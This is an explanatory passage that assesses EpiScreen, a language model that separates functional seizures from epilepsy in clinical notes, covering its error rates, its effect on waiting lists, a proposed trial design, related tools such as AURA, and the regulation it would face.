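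The next table applies these two sets of error rates to 1,000 patients in three hypothetical clinics. In the first, 10% of patients have functional seizures, about the share that Kerr's team gives for an outpatient epilepsy center. The second has the same mix of the two conditions as the Minnesota patients, and in the third the two conditions are equally common.

| Share with functional seizures | "Epilepsy" answers that are wrong, Minnesota error rates | "Functional" answers that are wrong, Minnesota error rates | "Epilepsy" answers that are wrong, Boston error rates | "Functional" answers that are wrong, Boston error rates |
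|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 of 921 (4%) | 12 of 79 (15%) | 41 of 857 (5%) | 83 of 142 (58%) |
| 21% | 71 of 847 (8%) | 11 of 153 (7%) | 87 of 801 (11%) | 73 of 199 (37%) |
| 50% | 167 of 660 (25%) | 7 of 340 (2%) | 203 of 657 (31%) | 46 of 343 (13%) |

"Epilepsy" answers are less reliable, and "functional" answers more reliable, in clinics where more of the patients have functional seizures. If the model's error rates were the same as in Minnesota, nearly every "functional" answer in the evenly mixed clinic would be right, but a quarter of the "epilepsy" answers would be wrong. Overall accuracy would be 83%, down from 92% with the Minnesota mix of patients.

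The difference in error rates between the two hospitals is more worrying. In an outpatient center with the Boston error rates, most of the patients EpiScreen classified as having functional seizures would actually have epilepsy, and a doctor might withhold their drugs. A different cut-off would reduce this error but would also detect fewer functional seizures, and the center would first have to know which hospital's error rates resembled its own.

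Both sets of results come from hospital stays, so they may not apply to an outpatient clinic. People with milder attacks or less detailed notes could be harder to classify.

### One patient on the waiting list

A hypothetical 29-year-old woman has had two attacks a month since the spring. Her sister says that during the attacks she shakes and doesn't respond to her name. Her routine EEG is normal. The neurologist is unsure of the diagnosis and refers her for video-EEG, but the wait is ten weeks. Zhou and colleagues propose using EpiScreen at this point to decide how urgently she needs the recording and to avoid giving her antiseizure drugs if she probably has functional seizures.

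If EpiScreen classifies a patient's seizures as functional, the neurologist could move her up the waiting list for video-EEG, so that she gets a firm diagnosis and starts psychological therapy sooner. But the neurologist could also move her down, since untreated epilepsy is more dangerous than an unconfirmed functional seizure. Zhou and colleagues do not specify which they intend. Kerr and colleagues want anyone whose history raises the possibility of functional seizures to have prompt further testing. Under that approach, mistaking epilepsy for functional seizures does fairly little harm, because the patient moves up the list and gets her video-EEG early.

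Decisions about drugs are harder. Kerr and colleagues argue that a written history, even with a score to help, is not reliable enough to guide treatment. In their experiment, when readers judged from the history that a patient had functional seizures, the best group was right 63% of the time and average readers were right 41% of the time.

EpiScreen's "functional" answers did much better than that in Minnesota, where about 93% matched the hospital's diagnosis, but in Boston only about 66% did. Adding a neurologist helped, but not enough to rule out epilepsy. In the 300-case test, the residents working with EpiScreen called 62 patients functional, and 14 of those had epilepsy according to the hospital. The senior neurologists working with it called 64 functional, and 13 of those had epilepsy. A doctor who stopped drugs based on these joint judgments would have taken them from a patient with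 epilepsy about one time in five. On this evidence, Kerr and colleagues' caution is the better policy.

If the woman has not started a drug yet, waiting ten weeks before prescribing is easier to justify than stopping a drug that may be working, although an epileptic seizure could still injure her in the meantime. She may also have both conditions, which EpiScreen cannot report.

If she has functional seizures, an answer of "epilepsy" carries a less obvious risk. It may strengthen a mistaken impression, lead to a first prescription and make the video-EEG seem less urgent. When the neurologist is undecided about a patient, the evenly mixed clinic is probably the closest match, and between a quarter and a third of the "epilepsy" answers there would be wrong.

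Meanwhile, the sister could film an attack. Kerr and colleagues cite evidence that when seizure specialists watch a video of an attack and judge it functional, they are right 92% of the time, and that they recognize 93% of functional seizures this way. With two attacks a month, she would have about five chances to record one before her appointment.

### Whether EpiScreen would save 8 to 12 weeks

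Zhou and colleagues suggest a saving of 8 to 12 weeks, which is the entire usual wait for video-EEG, but they do not propose replacing the test. If the woman still needs the recording, she gets an estimate ten weeks earlier, but her definite diagnosis comes no sooner.

Changing the order of the waiting list doesn't shorten it either. Suppose a unit records five patients a week and has 50 people waiting. Moving one patient from week ten to week one saves her nine weeks, but it also pushes one person from each of the first nine weeks into the next. Those nine people each wait a week longer, so the average wait stays the same. Moving her up may still be worthwhile if she needs the recording more than they do.

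The average wait falls only if fewer people need a hospital recording or hospitals can record more people. Other projects aim at this directly. UPMC reports that Kerr is exploring AI analysis of filmed seizures, partly to reduce the need for inpatient monitoring. Software that automatically analyzes long EEG recordings is also making video-EEG at home more practical.

EpiScreen could still reduce the time patients spend on the wrong treatment. One possible policy is to stop antiseizure drugs for ten weeks whenever EpiScreen classifies a patient's seizures as functional. If every patient in the outpatient center with 10% functional seizures were taking one of these drugs, then with the Minnesota error rates, 67 people would avoid a total of 670 weeks of unnecessary drugs, while 12 people with epilepsy would go untreated for a total of 120 weeks. The policy would do more good than harm unless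 a week of untreated epilepsy is at least five or six times as bad as a week of unnecessary drugs. With the Boston error rates, 59 people would avoid 590 weeks of unnecessary drugs, but 83 people with epilepsy would go untreated for 830 weeks, so the policy would do more harm than good on almost any view of how the two harms compare.

The ten-week wait for video-EEG is also a small part of the usual delay. Kerr and colleagues give a median of three years from a first functional seizure to the right diagnosis. The average is 8.6 years because some patients wait for decades. Removing the whole wait for video-EEG would shorten the median delay by only about 6%. Most of the lost time comes before anyone orders the test, while doctors treat the patient for epilepsy. A tool that prompted a referral in the first year could save far more time than one used after the referral, but it would have to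 work with primary care notes, which are sparser.

The claim of low cost has a similar weakness. Running EpiScreen costs little compared with a $15,000 admission, but a hospital saves that money only if it cancels the admission. Zhou and colleagues suggest that EpiScreen could be particularly useful in regions with few resources, where many patients will never have video-EEG. Its result would in practice be the final diagnosis there, although its developers do not claim that role for it. Clinics would also have few confirmed cases for checking its error rates. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well it would work in community hospitals or in other countries, where doctors write their notes differently.

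### What a prospective trial would measure

Josephson, Beniczky and colleagues (2026), in *A call for ethical, equitable, and effective artificial intelligence to improve care*, set out a roadmap for AI in epilepsy on behalf of the ILAE. They want developers who have tested a model on their own data to validate it elsewhere, then apply decision-curve analysis, which weighs the model's correct answers against its harmful mistakes much as the calculation of drug weeks does, and finally run trials in real care. A review found that by early 2024 only one AI system for epilepsy, which reads notes to find candidates for surgery, had been through a randomized trial. Josephson and colleagues repeated the search up to the end of October 2025 and found no others, only a published plan for a trial of AI-guided drug choice.

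EpiScreen's developers have completed part of this path by testing it at a second hospital, which many teams never do. But Josephson and colleagues note that accuracy usually falls in a new population, especially when independent researchers run the test. The Minnesota team prepared the notes and labels for both hospitals, so any flaw in its method would affect both results.

A sensible next step would be a silent trial. A hospital would enroll every adult referred for possible seizures, including those who turn out to have both conditions or neither. It would run EpiScreen on the notes available on the day of referral and store the result. Neurologists would treat the patients as usual, and neither they nor the specialists who read the video-EEG would see the result. Patients who had no attack during monitoring would need a year or more of follow-up, because dropping them would leave only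 the clearer cases.

Such a trial would measure sensitivity, specificity and calibration on the patients EpiScreen is meant for. Running the published FSLS calculator and a current general-purpose model on the same referrals would take little extra work and would finally allow a fair ranking of the three.

The trial would have to be large because the most dangerous mistakes are rare. With the same mix of patients and error rates as in Minnesota, a trial of 500 patients would produce about 77 "functional" answers, and about five would be wrong. The true error rate among "functional" answers could then plausibly be from 3% to 14%. With 2,000 patients, the range would narrow to about 5% to 11%.

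A silent trial can't show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the system's output. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign some neurologists or clinics to receive EpiScreen's output, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other patients. The main outcome could be the time from referral to a correct diagnosis. The weeks that patients spent on unnecessary drugs, and the weeks that people with epilepsy spent without treatment, would matter as much. The researchers would also need to count seizures, injuries, emergency visits and video-EEG admissions. If EpiScreen changed the order of the waiting list, they should include the patients who moved down it, because any harm to them would otherwise be missed.

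Josephson and colleagues make an exception for a model that a hospital builds only for itself. Such a model may not have to work elsewhere, provided that it works at that hospital and keeps learning from local data. A hospital could train its own EpiScreen on this basis, but each update would change the model's error rates, so the hospital would have to keep checking it against new video-EEG results.

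### Tools that already read epilepsy records in live care

Some hospitals already use language models on the records of current epilepsy patients, to find gaps in care rather than to diagnose seizures. West Virginia University's health system built one called AURA (Autonomous Registry and Analytics) into its electronic records, which include 3,348 people with epilepsy. According to the American Epilepsy Society's *AI-Powered Patient Registry Identifies Care Gaps, Helps Specialists Connect the Dots* (2025), AURA reviewed the files for 820 scheduled neurology visits during a 90-day evaluation. It found 88 patients (11%) who met the criteria for drug-resistant epilepsy but had no referral for surgery. It also flagged missing or outdated tests, such as MRI scans.

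AURA consists of several AI agents, each with one task, such as finding surgery candidates. Another model compares their output with the record and sends it back until the two match. This check can catch an invented test result but not a mistake already in the record.

AURA's work is easier to check than EpiScreen's. A neurologist can confirm in a few minutes that a patient has tried two drugs and never had a surgical assessment, but confirming that someone has functional seizures may take days of monitoring. The announcement reports that teams recognized possible candidates faster, but not how many of the 88 flags were correct, how many eligible patients AURA missed or how many people later had surgery.

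A smaller project gives some idea of how often such flags are correct. Ge and colleagues' review describes a hospital that used an open model, Mistral 7B, for 12 months to look for surgery candidates among 310 patients. Staff reviewed the 15 patients with the highest scores, and eight met the criteria for a surgical assessment. Nobody reviewed the other 295, so the number of missed candidates is unknown. The model sometimes invented or omitted facts, and it repeated outdated statements that doctors had copied from one note to the next. EpiScreen could easily have that last problem, because doctors can copy a mistaken epilepsy diagnosis from note to note for years.

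AURA might also help people with functional seizures, although it wasn't designed to. If functional seizures were as common among AURA's 88 patients as among specialist referrals (20% to 30%), 18 to 26 of them would have the condition, and the video-EEG normally done before epilepsy surgery should reveal it. A simple search for patients whose drugs have failed would find these people without having to diagnose them from their notes.

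### Regulation and availability

Several AI products for epilepsy have official clearance, and nearly all of them analyze signals or video. Josephson and colleagues list SCORE-AI, which sorts routine EEG recordings into normal and several kinds of abnormal and is approved in the United States and Europe. EpiWatch, which detects convulsions through a smartwatch, has American approval, and Nelli, which detects seizures on video, has European certification. Josephson and colleagues also describe models that predict the results of surgery or help choose drugs, mostly from clinical data, but these have not gone through the clearance process.

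EpiScreen would face different rules in the two markets. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals, not analyze medical images or signals, and let professionals independently review the basis for its advice so that they don't rely mainly on the software. EpiScreen reads text and is meant for neurologists, so the dispute would be over the last condition. It highlights the sentences in a note that influenced its answer, but a neurologist can't trace how its 70 billion parameters combined them. FSLS would meet that condition more easily because its weights are published.

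The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is stricter. It puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which requires an assessment by an outside body. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, which could happen if someone with epilepsy were taken off their medication.

Zhou and colleagues do not report any application for clearance or any use of EpiScreen in patient care, and they do not offer the fine-tuned models for download. Another hospital could use their published settings to train its own version on the Boston notes, but it would be responsible for testing the result. The FSLS calculator, by contrast, is already online.
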